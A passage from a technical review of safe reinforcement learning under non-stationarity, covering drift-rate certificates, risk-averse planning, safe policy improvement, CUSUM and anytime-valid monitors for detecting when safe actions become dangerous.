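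They also set the drift rates by hand, to 0.1 in the grid worlds and 0.01 on the Moon. In the grid worlds, each safety value can change in one step by up to 0.1 times its starting value. About a third of the starting values are larger than 1 in absolute value, so they could change faster than the assumed rate. The agent's perfect record is encouraging, but the safety theorem's assumptions did not strictly hold.

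### Time as a stand-in for unseen partners

A time kernel can also represent changes whose cause the agent cannot observe. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) considers several agents that tune their own controllers but share one reward. Each agent knows only its own settings and those of its neighbours. When a more distant agent changes its settings, the same known settings give a different reward, so the shared reward function seems to each agent to change over time even though it is fixed.

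In a trial with three isolated agents, one kept its settings constant while the other two tuned theirs. The constant agent's reward changed smoothly at first, more abruptly around the middle of the run, and smoothly again towards the end, probably because cautious agents start with few certified settings, explore widely once they have more, and finally settle down. Tokmak and colleagues therefore add a rougher component to the time kernel and give it the most weight halfway through the run.

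Each agent then predicts one step ahead. It needs a bound B on the function's irregularity but no separate drift rate. In simulations with four and eight agents, and in one with four vehicles following a leader, the agents improved the reward without violating the limit. The kernel fits because its designers knew why the environment would change and roughly when, so it would not fit partners that began exploring late.

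### Where a drift rate could come from

Some drift rates could come from physics. A manufacturer may know the maximum rate at which a bearing wears, and astronomers can calculate how the Sun moves across the lunar sky, but there is no comparable way to bound how fast a patient's nervous system changes. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes even an upper bound on a fixed function's Lipschitz constant as "not trivial" to determine in practice, and a bound on the drift rate must also hold in the future.

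Past records help estimate how fast a value changes, but noise limits their precision. If each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two readings has noise of about 1.4. An engineer who compares readings 100 sessions apart can estimate the average drift to within about 0.014 per session. But this comparison would miss a fall of 2 that recovered in between. Readings taken close together would catch the fall, but noise would blur it. The fastest drift on record is also only a lower limit on how fast the value can move.

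Another option is to calculate the rate from the kernel. If B is a valid bound for a kernel with the time factor above, then no value can change by more than about B/τ in one step. The rate then doesn't have to be supplied separately, but it is only as reliable as B, which is no easier to establish here than in SafeOpt.

Li and colleagues also require one rate to cover every action, which can make it needlessly high. In the sliding-disc problem, where the formula gives the true speeds, no value inside the safe disc moves by more than about 0.13 per step. The fastest value moves by about 0.38, in a distant corner of the square where every action is unsafe. A valid L(t) must therefore be at least 0.38, and at that rate even the safest possible action, with a margin of 1, would stay certified for only one further step without new data. The safety argument doesn't seem to need a common rate,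 because the agent widens each interval separately. A rate for each action would be less wasteful, but someone would have to find many rates instead of one.

*Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Brunzema et al., 2025) addresses problems without safety limits. It avoids the need for exact prior knowledge by resetting the model when new data contradict it. If there are safety limits, the first contradictory reading may itself violate them.

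### Too high or too low

If the assumed rate is too high, the agent gives up safe actions early and spends its trials renewing certificates. Any action whose margin is smaller than L has no certificate. Li and colleagues say that an agent that plans for change inevitably loses some reward, and that a tighter bound on the rate reduces the loss.

If the agent assumes too low a rate of change, its certificates last too long. Suppose an action's true value starts at its lower bound of 0.6 and falls by 0.10 per step, while the agent assumes it falls by 0.05. Without new data, the action is unsafe from step 7 but stays certified until step 11.

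New data may not help either. Because the agent keeps the higher of the two candidate bounds, bad readings can lower a bound by at most L per step. When the electrode shift made setting 2 harmful, its lower bound was 7.6, which is 2.6 above the threshold. With a drift rate of 0.05 per session, the setting would stay certified for another 51 sessions, however clearly the readings showed harm. SafeOpt would do much worse, because it would never withdraw the certificate.

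A valid rate for that night would have been 3.3, which is larger than any setting's margin. If the physician could not tell in advance which night the electrode would shift, the rate would have had to be 3.3 every night, and the stimulator would have had no permitted setting even during the 100 days when nothing changed.

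## Can an agent prepare for a change before it happens?

A drift rate limits how long an agent may rely on an old reading, but some actions commit the agent for longer than that. A rover that starts across an icy bridge has to finish the crossing even if the ice gets worse, so before it sets out it needs to account for how the ice might change. It could plan for the worst future that the drift rate allows. It could also extrapolate from past results, or learn which conditions tend to follow which.

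### Planning for the worst permitted future

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner, RATS (Risk-Averse Tree Search), starts from a correct model of the present and considers a set of models that widens from there. Two caps determine how fast the set widens. L_p limits how much the transition probabilities can change in one step, and L_r limits how much the rewards can change in one step.

RATS measures change in the probabilities by the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Shifting 10 percent of the probability to a neighbouring cell of a grid gives a distance of 0.1, and shifting it five cells away gives 0.5. For a moment n steps ahead, RATS considers every transition model within n·L_p of the present one, and every expected reward within n·(L_p + L_r) of its present value.

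Suppose crossing a bridge never fails now, a hole lies one cell from the path, and L_p is 0.05. The planner must allow for a 5 percent chance of falling one step ahead, 25 percent five steps ahead, and 100 percent twenty steps ahead, so the agent can cross now but cannot count on crossing later.

To choose an action, RATS builds a tree of its possible moves and the states they could lead to, down to a fixed depth. It assumes that it will always pick the move with the highest value and that the environment will always follow the permitted model with the lowest. It then takes the best first move, receives a new model of the present and starts again. RATS requires each future model to be close enough to today's model, but not to the model one step before it. This simplifies the search, but it also lets the worst-case model swing between extremes faster than the caps allow, which makes the plan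 more cautious.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson also give a formula for nature's choice:

p = (1 − λ)·p₀ + λ·p_worst, with λ = min( 1, n·L_p / W(p_worst, p₀) ).

p₀ is today's distribution, p_worst puts all the probability on the worst next state, and W is the Wasserstein distance. This formula doesn't always find the worst case. Suppose a move currently leads with certainty to a cell worth 1, and the permitted change is 1. A cell worth 0 lies at distance 1, and a cell worth −0.1 lies at distance 10. The formula shifts a tenth of the probability to the far cell, which lowers the expected value to 0.89. Shifting all of it to the near cell uses the same permitted change and lowers the expected value to 0. RATS can therefore be less cautious than its caps require.

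In the test, an agent starts between two goals worth +1, near holes worth −1. The goal on the right is closer, so a discount factor of 0.9 makes it worth more. At first every move works, but later the chance that a move to the left or right slips sideways grows to 0.45. A parameter sets whether the slipping happens on the left bridge, the right bridge or partly on both. RATS searched six steps ahead, far enough to reach the end of every path, with L_p set to 1. Lecarpentier and Rachelson compared it with a planner that uses the current model for all future steps and with one given the true future model. Each planner ran 96 episodes of at most 10 steps.

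RATS always set off to the left, while the planner that planned with today's model always went right. RATS did better when the right bridge became slippery and worse when the left one did, but its return varied less overall. In the worst 5 percent of episodes, RATS had the highest average return of the three planners. It did better there than even the planner that was given the future changes, because that planner maximises the overall average return, even if the agent occasionally falls.

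This is good evidence that worst-case planning limits bad outcomes, but the test used a very loose cap on change. An L_p of 1 allows for a move two steps ahead to be certain to land two cells from the intended one, which is worse than anything that happened in the simulation. The computation required also limits the search's use, since each extra step of depth can multiply the work by the number of states times the number of actions.

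### Learning the new world while planning

*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does not require a correct model of the current environment. It assumes only that a person or an automatic detector tells the agent that the environment has changed, but not how. Its algorithm, ADA-MCTS, at first plans as though every move will end in the worst state it could lead to. As the agent moves, a neural network learns the new transition probabilities.

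The network produces many predictions for each move. If they disagree, the agent lacks data. If they agree that the outcome varies, the variation is real and more data won't remove it. ADA-MCTS compares both kinds of uncertainty with their levels under the old model. In parts of the map where neither has risen by more than a set threshold, it plans with the learned probabilities. Elsewhere it keeps assuming the worst.

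Luo and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds: a cliff edge, a frozen lake with holes, and a modified version of the bridge. In the original worlds, a move went as intended with probability 0.7. They then changed this probability to values between 0.4 and 1. The table gives average discounted rewards for some of the settings. The ordinary search uses an estimate of the old model, without pessimism.

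| World and new probability | Ordinary search, old model | RATS, old model | RATS, correct new model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 0.4 | −0.518 | 0.079 | 0.650 | 0.778 |
| Cliff, 1.0 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.694 |
| Frozen lake, 0.4 | −0.892 | 0.264 | 0.401 | 0.426 |
| Frozen lake, 1.0 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.707 | −0.684 | −0.660 | −0.642 |
| Bridge, 1.0 | 0.729 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.183 |

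ADA-MCTS beat RATS with the old model in 17 of the 18 settings and RATS with the correct new model in 16. In the rows for 1.0, the world had become perfectly predictable, but RATS with the old model was so pessimistic that it earned no reward. ADA-MCTS did better because it could learn that the danger had gone, though it still earned less than the ordinary search. On the bridge, where no route is safe, caution helped little at any setting.

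Part of the advantage over RATS probably comes from search depth. Luo and colleagues limited RATS to three steps ahead because deeper searches took hours per decision, yet the goal on the frozen lake is at least six moves from the start. They also report rewards rather than falls, so the results don't show how often the agent fell while it was still learning.

### Extrapolating a policy's record

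A planner needs a model of how the world works. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast a policy's results directly. Their algorithm, SPIN, begins with a policy that someone already trusts, such as a doctor's prescription. It replaces that policy only if a new one will probably do at least as well in a chosen future episode:

Pr( ρ(new, k + δ) ≥ ρ(trusted, k + δ) ) ≥ 1 − α.

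Here ρ is expected performance, k is the latest episode, δ is how far ahead the forecast reaches, and α is the permitted risk. In effect, SPIN issues a certificate for a future date. But the certificate only compares the new policy with the trusted one, so if the trusted treatment becomes harmful, a new treatment can pass the test and still do harm.

Chandak and colleagues first considered using a drift rate, and they show why it gives little help over long episodes. If transition probabilities can change by ε_P and rewards by ε_R between episodes, performance can change by up to

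γ·R_max·ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest reward in one step. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, fixed rewards and an ε_P of only 0.001, performance could change by 9.9 per episode. Since total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, about 20 episodes would be enough for the best possible policy to become the worst. They prove that some worlds do change this fast, so a better proof cannot tighten the bound.

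SPIN therefore assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, built from a fixed number of known functions such as sine waves. It works in four steps.

1. It divides the past data in two. One part serves to find a promising candidate, and the other to test it. Otherwise SPIN might pick a candidate that only looked good by luck.
2. It estimates how the candidate would have done in each past episode, without running it. If the candidate would have chosen the recorded actions twice as often as the policy then in use, their rewards count double. This method is called importance sampling.
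3. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to the future episode.
4. It puts confidence intervals around the forecasts for both policies. The candidate replaces the trusted policy only if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the other.

SPIN computes its intervals with the wild bootstrap. It takes the gaps between the estimates and the fitted curve, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds the gaps back to the curve and fits a new curve. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance. The method can handle estimates that are much noisier in some episodes than others, but Chandak and colleagues prove the intervals correct only in the limit of infinite data.

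In the stimulator example, a forecast can give warning before a setting becomes harmful. Suppose the true score of setting 2 starts at 7.8 and falls by 0.02 per session, so the setting first does harm in session 141. If the noise averages out, an interval around the average of all readings, like the one used earlier, stays above the threshold until after 127 harmful sessions. An interval around a straight-line forecast for the next session drops below the threshold after 121 readings, with 19 safe sessions left.

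However, importance sampling is poorly suited to a pessimistic agent. It requires past policies to have given every action some chance of being chosen, but such an agent never takes an action without a certificate. The agent can therefore use its data to evaluate new ways of mixing certified actions, but not policies that include uncertified ones.

### How often SPIN returned an unsafe policy

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system, in which users' interests vary with the seasons, and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which each episode is one day for a patient whose sensitivity to insulin varies over time. The trusted policy was close to optimal at the start, and the permitted risk was 5 percent. The table shows how often the returned policy was worse than the trusted one in the recommender test, averaged over 1,000 configurations of each algorithm.

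| Algorithm | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes a fixed world | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN slightly exceeded its limit at the two higher speeds, but it was much safer than the alternatives. It also stayed near 5 percent in the diabetes simulator, although the trends there don't exactly fit the assumed curves. So the forecast helped even when the model of the trend was only approximate. When the recommender's users didn't change, though, SPIN improved on the trusted policy by only 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the test that assumes a fixed world.

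The test that assumes a fixed world failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made its performance estimates noisier, which lowered confidence in new policies, so the agent kept the trusted one more often. Slow drift can therefore be harmful even when each step is small.

In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer could not see what smooth performance implied about the underlying world, and another asked how many real problems would meet the smoothness condition. Chandak and colleagues suggest that users check the fit of the curve before they rely on it. This check can rule out a curve that doesn't match past performance, but it can't show that the pattern will continue.

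### Recognising conditions and predicting the next ones

A forecast of one score leaves out why the score changes. If the cause is a condition such as heavy traffic or a different patient, the agent can try to identify it and adjust its behaviour. Researchers call these conditions the context.

In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to infer hidden conditions from its latest observations. In one test, the length and mass of a pole differed from episode to episode, and the agent had to work out how the pole behaved while swinging it upright. Most violations occurred with the most extreme poles and carts, whose behaviour differed most from what the agent had learned in pre-training. Conditions changed only between episodes, so the agent had to recognise the current conditions but did not have to predict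 the next ones.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a survey, criticises several standard models of changing environments, including the one behind RATS, for not predicting how conditions will develop, which leaves agents that use them able only to react. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a system meant to address this problem, and tests it on a simulated car merging onto a highway.

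In this test, the context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. LILAC+ counts how often each context has followed each of the others and uses the counts to predict the next one. If it predicts denser traffic, it requires larger gaps between cars. It also divides a total budget for safety costs over the remaining steps and allows less per step when it predicts danger. If the learned policy proposes an action that breaks the current limits, LILAC+ replaces it.

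| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The figures here are averages over 30 runs with 10 random seeds, under strong changes in traffic. Fixed limits alone removed 97 percent of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the rest and gave up another 8 percent of the reward. It also kept slightly less clearance from other cars than the agent with fixed limits did, which suggests that it timed its caution better rather than being more cautious all the time.

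However, LILAC+ read the current context directly from the simulator instead of inferring it from the car's observations. The test therefore shows what an agent can do with accurate knowledge of current traffic, which a real car would have to get from imperfect sensors.

### Can the agent recover fast enough?

Even a correct forecast may come too late for the agent to learn new behaviour. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compares the predicted change with changes from which the agent has recovered before. A neural network summarises recent observations as a point κ in an abstract space, and a second network predicts where that point will be ten updates later. The ratio is

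ρ = A / (C + ε), with A = ‖κ(t + 10) − κ(t)‖.

(This ρ is not the performance measure in SPIN.) A is the size of the predicted change, C is the recovery threshold, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Tomashevskiy sets C to a high quantile of the sizes of past changes after which violations stayed below a tolerated level. If ρ is above 1, the agent lowers the risk it will accept from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ·(ρ − 1), where λ sets the strength of the response.

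The rule for C has a weakness, because it leaves out the changes from which the agent did not recover. Suppose the agent recovered from all 100 changes of size 1 but from only 20 of 100 changes of size 3. The 90th percentile of the successful cases is 3. The agent would then treat a change of size 3 as manageable, although it failed to recover from four out of five such changes.

Tomashevskiy tested two uses of the ratio in the same highway simulator. A penalty reduces the reward for risky actions during learning, while a shield blocks such actions before the car takes them. Each version ran for 20,000 steps with 10 random seeds, and at each step the traffic conditions had a 50 percent chance of switching. The table gives the share of steps with a violation.

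| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000-step stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

Combining the shield with the penalty led to the fewest violations in the first 1,000 steps, but its lead over the shield alone is well within the statistical uncertainty. The shield alone did better on the other two measures. Tomashevskiy does not fully analyze driving performance, so it is unclear how much the extra safety reduced reward.

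The first column gives the average over 1,000-step stretches and the last gives the worst stretch, so the last figure can never be smaller than the first. But it is smaller for the penalty alone and for the shield alone. If both columns come from the same runs, as the definitions imply, at least some of these figures must be wrong.

The first column also gives little information about recovery from a single change. A switch has a 50 percent chance of happening at every step, so each 1,000-step window contains about 500 switches, and the windows overlap, as Tomashevskiy acknowledges. Prediction is also hard under these conditions. If the context updates at every step, about five switches happen between a forecast and the time it covers, so current traffic gives almost no clue to traffic at that time. The lower violation rates may well be real, but they seem to come more from shielding than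 from foresight.

### When the change is of a new kind

RATS can prepare for a change it has never experienced, provided the change stays within the caps. The agent on the bridge had never encountered a slippery surface but still allowed for one. However, a sudden break can exceed any cap that leaves the agent free to act. Similarly, the shifted electrode would have required a drift rate larger than any setting's margin.

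ADA-MCTS has no cap to exceed, but its worst case includes only the states that the agent thinks a move could lead to. Moves in the test worlds already went wrong 30 percent of the time before the change, so the new worlds only made familiar accidents more or less common. If the ground had never been slippery, the agent might not have considered a slip.

The overnight electrode shift after 100 good sessions is a harder test of extrapolation than steady decline. A straight-line forecast keeps the setting certified for 29 harmful sessions, far fewer than the 465 with a plain average, but it fits a continuing trend to a single jump. After 100 harmful sessions it predicts a score of 3.7, although the true score has stayed at 4.5. SPIN's curves would respond differently in detail, but Chandak and colleagues say their method does not cover sudden jumps, such as those from physical damage to a robot,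 or changes caused by the agent's own actions.

Only the LILAC+ highway study, one of the two, includes changes that were absent from training. Tomashevskiy reports that in this test, too, the agent committed fewer violations with LILAC+ than with fixed limits or no limits. But the agent could read the new conditions from the simulator, so it never had to detect that they were unfamiliar.

An agent that uses the adjustment-speed ratio still has to notice a change, because it measures change only in the space its network has learned. If the network never learned to represent a hazard such as ice, the predicted change could be close to zero while the road became dangerous. The recovery threshold can also become outdated. Tomashevskiy cites research showing that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, so an agent may no longer recover from changes it handled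 well when the threshold was set.

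## How can an agent notice that a safe action has become dangerous?

An agent that did not foresee a change may still detect it from what happens when it acts. How soon it can do so depends on what it observes:

- Some agents measure the safety value itself, with noise, as the stimulator does after each session.
- Others can record near misses, such as how close a car came to the one in front.
- An agent with a model of its world can track prediction errors, the gaps between what the model predicted and what happened.
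- Inputs such as camera images or users' messages may start to look different. This can warn the agent before it acts, although many such changes are harmless.
- In the worst case, the agent learns of the danger only from an accident.

An agent that sees only accidents cannot raise an alarm until the first one has happened, which is too late if a single accident would be a catastrophe.

Suppose a car's clearance from an obstacle follows a normal distribution with a mean of three standard deviations, and a clearance below zero is a collision. The risk is about 0.14 percent per pass. Worn brakes then reduce the mean clearance to two standard deviations, which raises the risk to 2.3 percent. An agent that sees only collisions doesn't learn that anything is wrong until it has one, which takes 44 passes on average. An agent that measures the clearance needs about 14 passes, by a formula given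 below, and the chance of a collision in 14 passes is about 28 percent.

### The cumulative-sum test

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. The agent needs the distribution f₀ of readings before the change and a distribution f₁ for readings after it. For each new reading x it computes

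ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

which is positive if the reading fits the changed world better. It then updates a running sum W that cannot fall below zero:

W_new = max( 0, W_old + ℓ(x) ).

The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Without the floor at zero, a long safe record would push the sum far below zero, and new evidence of danger would first have to raise it back to zero. The plain average in the stimulator example had this weakness, which is why dropping setting 2 took 465 harmful sessions.

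With CUSUM, the same agent could assume an average score of 7.8 before a change and 5, the safety threshold, after it. With a noise level of 1, this gives ℓ(x) = 2.8 · (6.4 − x). Readings of 7.9 and 7.2 leave W at zero. After the electrode shifts, a reading of 4.1 raises W to 6.4, and then a reading of 5.0 raises it to 10.4. With b = 6.9, the alarm comes after the second harmful session.

The test would rarely raise an alarm if the true score fell only to 7, because most readings would still be above 6.4. But it would soon raise one if the score fell to 6, which is still safe.

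### How many risky actions come before the alarm

Lowering the threshold makes the alarm faster but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated readings whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of b = 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. With b = 1, it would have been faster but would also have raised a false alarm long before the change.

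How fast could any test be? *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, credits his 1971 paper with the first theory of the worst-case delay. If false alarms come on average γ steps apart, the minimum delay is approximately

ln(γ) / D(f₁‖f₀).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old data, which equals the average of ℓ(x) after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that the detector has to collect ln(γ) units of evidence and each observation supplies D units on average. The paper applies the formula to language models that begin to make things up partway through a text, and estimates D at about 3.5 units per token (a word or part of a word), so in principle a detector could react almost at once.

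For normally distributed readings, D is half the square of the shift, where the shift is measured in standard deviations. The table is based on a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Evidence per reading | Delay by the formula | Average delay of CUSUM, finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 |
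| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,382 | 240 |

The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the time between CUSUM's false alarms grows in proportion to eᵇ but need not equal it. For small shifts the time is much longer than eᵇ, so the agent can use a threshold well below ln(γ) and react sooner. The last column uses a standard correction for this effect, and it also shows that the 60 readings in the example from Xie and colleagues were a lucky run.

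When an agent monitors an action by taking it, each step of delay is another risky action. By the formula, a stimulator used once a day would give 14 risky treatments after a shift of one standard deviation and 55 after a shift half as large. Using the setting less often would spread these treatments over more time but wouldn't reduce their number before the alarm. Allowing one false alarm per 100 steps instead of one per 1,000 shortens the delay by only a third.

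The delay is longest for actions close to the safety threshold, because a small fall is enough to make them dangerous and small falls are the hardest to detect. Setting 2 has to lose 2.8 points to reach the threshold, and the formula gives a delay of about two sessions for a fall of that size. Setting 3 has to lose only 1.1 points, and the delay is about 11 sessions.

### Checking at every step

CUSUM requires a good description of the data before and after the change, and it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. An operator may prefer a method that assumes little about the data and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

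An ordinary statistical test does not provide this limit if the agent repeats it after every step. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show this by simulating yes-or-no outcomes and computing a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10 percent of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. When they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the share of runs in which it was wrong at least once quickly rose above 10 percent, because each check added another chance of error. Dividing the 10 percent among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test slow, because it ignores how much data successive checks share.

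Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. Their guarantee covers every step at once, so the agent can check as often as it likes. Many of them work like a betting game, as Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the risk of harm is at most ε. After each action, with z = 1 for harm and z = 0 otherwise, the money is multiplied by

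1 + λ·(z − ε).

The tester must choose the stake λ before seeing z. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is then at most δ, however long the game lasts.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and a fixed stake of 2, each harmful outcome multiplies the money by 2.8 and each harmless one by 0.8. At a true risk of 10 percent, the money stays the same on average. At 40 percent, it typically grows by about a third per step and reaches 10 units after about 8 steps.

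However, the test is much slower if the change comes late. A hundred harmless steps would leave the tester with almost no money, and the same 40 percent risk would then take about 89 steps to detect. Timans and colleagues' bound on the delay also grows with the time before the change. They reduce the problem by setting the stake from recent outcomes only, so the tester bets little or nothing while the action looks safe. But they warn that using a short window of outcomes makes false alarms more likely.

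*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-detectors, which open a new account with one unit at every step and add up the balances. Old losses then matter little, because new accounts keep opening. Like CUSUM, e-detectors guarantee a minimum average time before a false alarm, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. In the example, an alarm threshold of 1,000 units guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps before a false alarm, and the delay in detecting a late change falls from 89 steps to fewer than 20.

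### Ignoring harmless change

Many monitors raise an alarm whenever the data look different, which causes many needless alarms if most changes are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. They developed their method for predictive models, where an error counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0. For an agent, a loss of 1 could mean that an action broke a safety limit or came too close to it. The risk is the expected loss.

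The monitor tests the hypothesis that the average risk since deployment has never exceeded the original risk by more than a chosen tolerance. It computes an upper bound on the original risk from earlier test data, and it computes a lower bound on the average risk since deployment after each new outcome. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so repeated checks do not add false alarms.

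In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas showed a network images of handwritten digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line or moved to one side. They used batches of 50 images and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, and repeated each run 50 times. Only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although people would probably find them the easiest to read. In a second test, with photographs at three levels of fog and a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest fog consistently set it off. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have raised an alarm in every case.

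Timans and colleagues test a stricter hypothesis, that the risk is within the limit at every step and not just on average. In their experiments, a simple running average of the losses raised too many false alarms. The betting tests kept false alarms within the permitted rate but took longer to react.

### When outcomes are missing or scarce

All these tests require the true outcomes, which may arrive late or never. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first model's error in each case. The second model only has to separate large errors from small ones. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off, then count how often the estimated errors for new cases exceed it.

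Their hypothesis is that the average share of large errors since deployment has not risen by more than the tolerance. A confidence sequence again allows a check after every case. The guarantee also assumes that the share of cases the second model wrongly flags as large errors does not increase after deployment.

In tests with thousands of artificial shifts, the method detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. The comparison is not quite even, because harmful shifts were defined separately for each method, as those it would have detected from the true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful for the first method and 1,218 for the second. On US census data from different states and years, the first method detected 48 percent of the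 harmful shifts, and about 2 percent of its alarms were false.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead tracks how much models disagree about new cases, and also reports few false alarms when the data change harmlessly. But a monitor that uses only inputs will miss any change that doesn't affect them, such as when the electrode moves but the patient looks the same before each session.

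A few true outcomes can make up for missing labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to predict the missing labels, then uses the labelled cases to correct that model's bias. Suppose the predictions imply a 4 percent error rate across many unlabelled cases. In a smaller labelled sample, the predictions imply 3 percent, but the true rate is 9 percent. The monitor adds the 6-point difference to the original 4 percent and estimates the overall error rate at 10 percent.

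The monitor tests the same hypothesis as in Podkopaev and Ramdas, and it can check at every step for the same reason. The guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, because the labelled cases correct them on average. Poor guesses only make the estimate noisier and delay the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In an image task with slowly worsening noise, the average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A monitor with no labels never raised one. In a second task, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and the average risk crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the one that used only labelled cases. Guessing labels for the unlabelled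 cases helped, but in the second task the agent would still have acted for about 300 steps after the change. The alarms were this late even though the default settings allowed a 25 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### Monitoring the model behind the certificate

Prediction errors can reveal a change before any harm occurs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies betting tests to the sets of possible models used in robust planning. A robust plan keeps its guarantee as long as the world matches some model in the set, so the monitor tests whether it still does. The monitor places only bets that would not make money on average under any model in the set, so a change within the set causes no more false alarms than the test allows.

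In one example, an agent walks along a row of 13 cells. In the set of models, each move succeeds with a probability between 65 and 85 percent. An unmodelled wind then raises the success rate to 95 percent for moves to the right and lowers it to 55 percent for moves to the left. The agent goes left 90 percent of the time. The table shows how long different monitors took to raise the alarm.

| What the monitor uses | Average steps to alarm |
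|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the wind | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each move | 350 |
| Only how likely the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and move | 2,100 |

The position-based monitor can combine evidence from the whole row because the wind pushes the same way everywhere. The monitor in the last row has to learn the wind separately in each cell. Even with full knowledge of the wind, a monitor needs 130 steps to detect the change, partly because it has to rule out every model in a fairly wide set. A more pessimistic agent uses a wider set, so its monitor takes longer to detect that the set no longer contains the true environment.

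Some errors also cancel out. If the agent moves left and right equally often, 75 percent of its moves succeed overall, as the original model predicted. A monitor that uses only the predicted likelihoods then detects no change, although the success rates in both directions have changed.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for monitoring the certificate itself. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns every state a nonnegative number, which is at least 1 in unsafe states. If B does not rise on average as the system moves, a system that starts where B = 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever becoming unsafe. The method places bets that B will rise, and if the total winnings grow large enough, the certificate has probably stopped being valid.

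Cao and colleagues tried this on a robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained model. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and stopped the arm whenever the alarm went off. They compared three versions of the alarm, which required different amounts of evidence early in a run.

| Alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the safe workspace |
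|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.1% |
| More evidence required early on | 10% | 36.1% |
| Same evidence required throughout | 10% | 22.2% |
| Less evidence required early on | about 27% | 10.6% |

The most sensitive version of the monitor prevented most of the unsafe runs and raised no alarms in fault-free runs. In some of the other unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. The alarm also did not help the arm finish its work, as only about 6 percent of the faulty runs completed their task with or without it.

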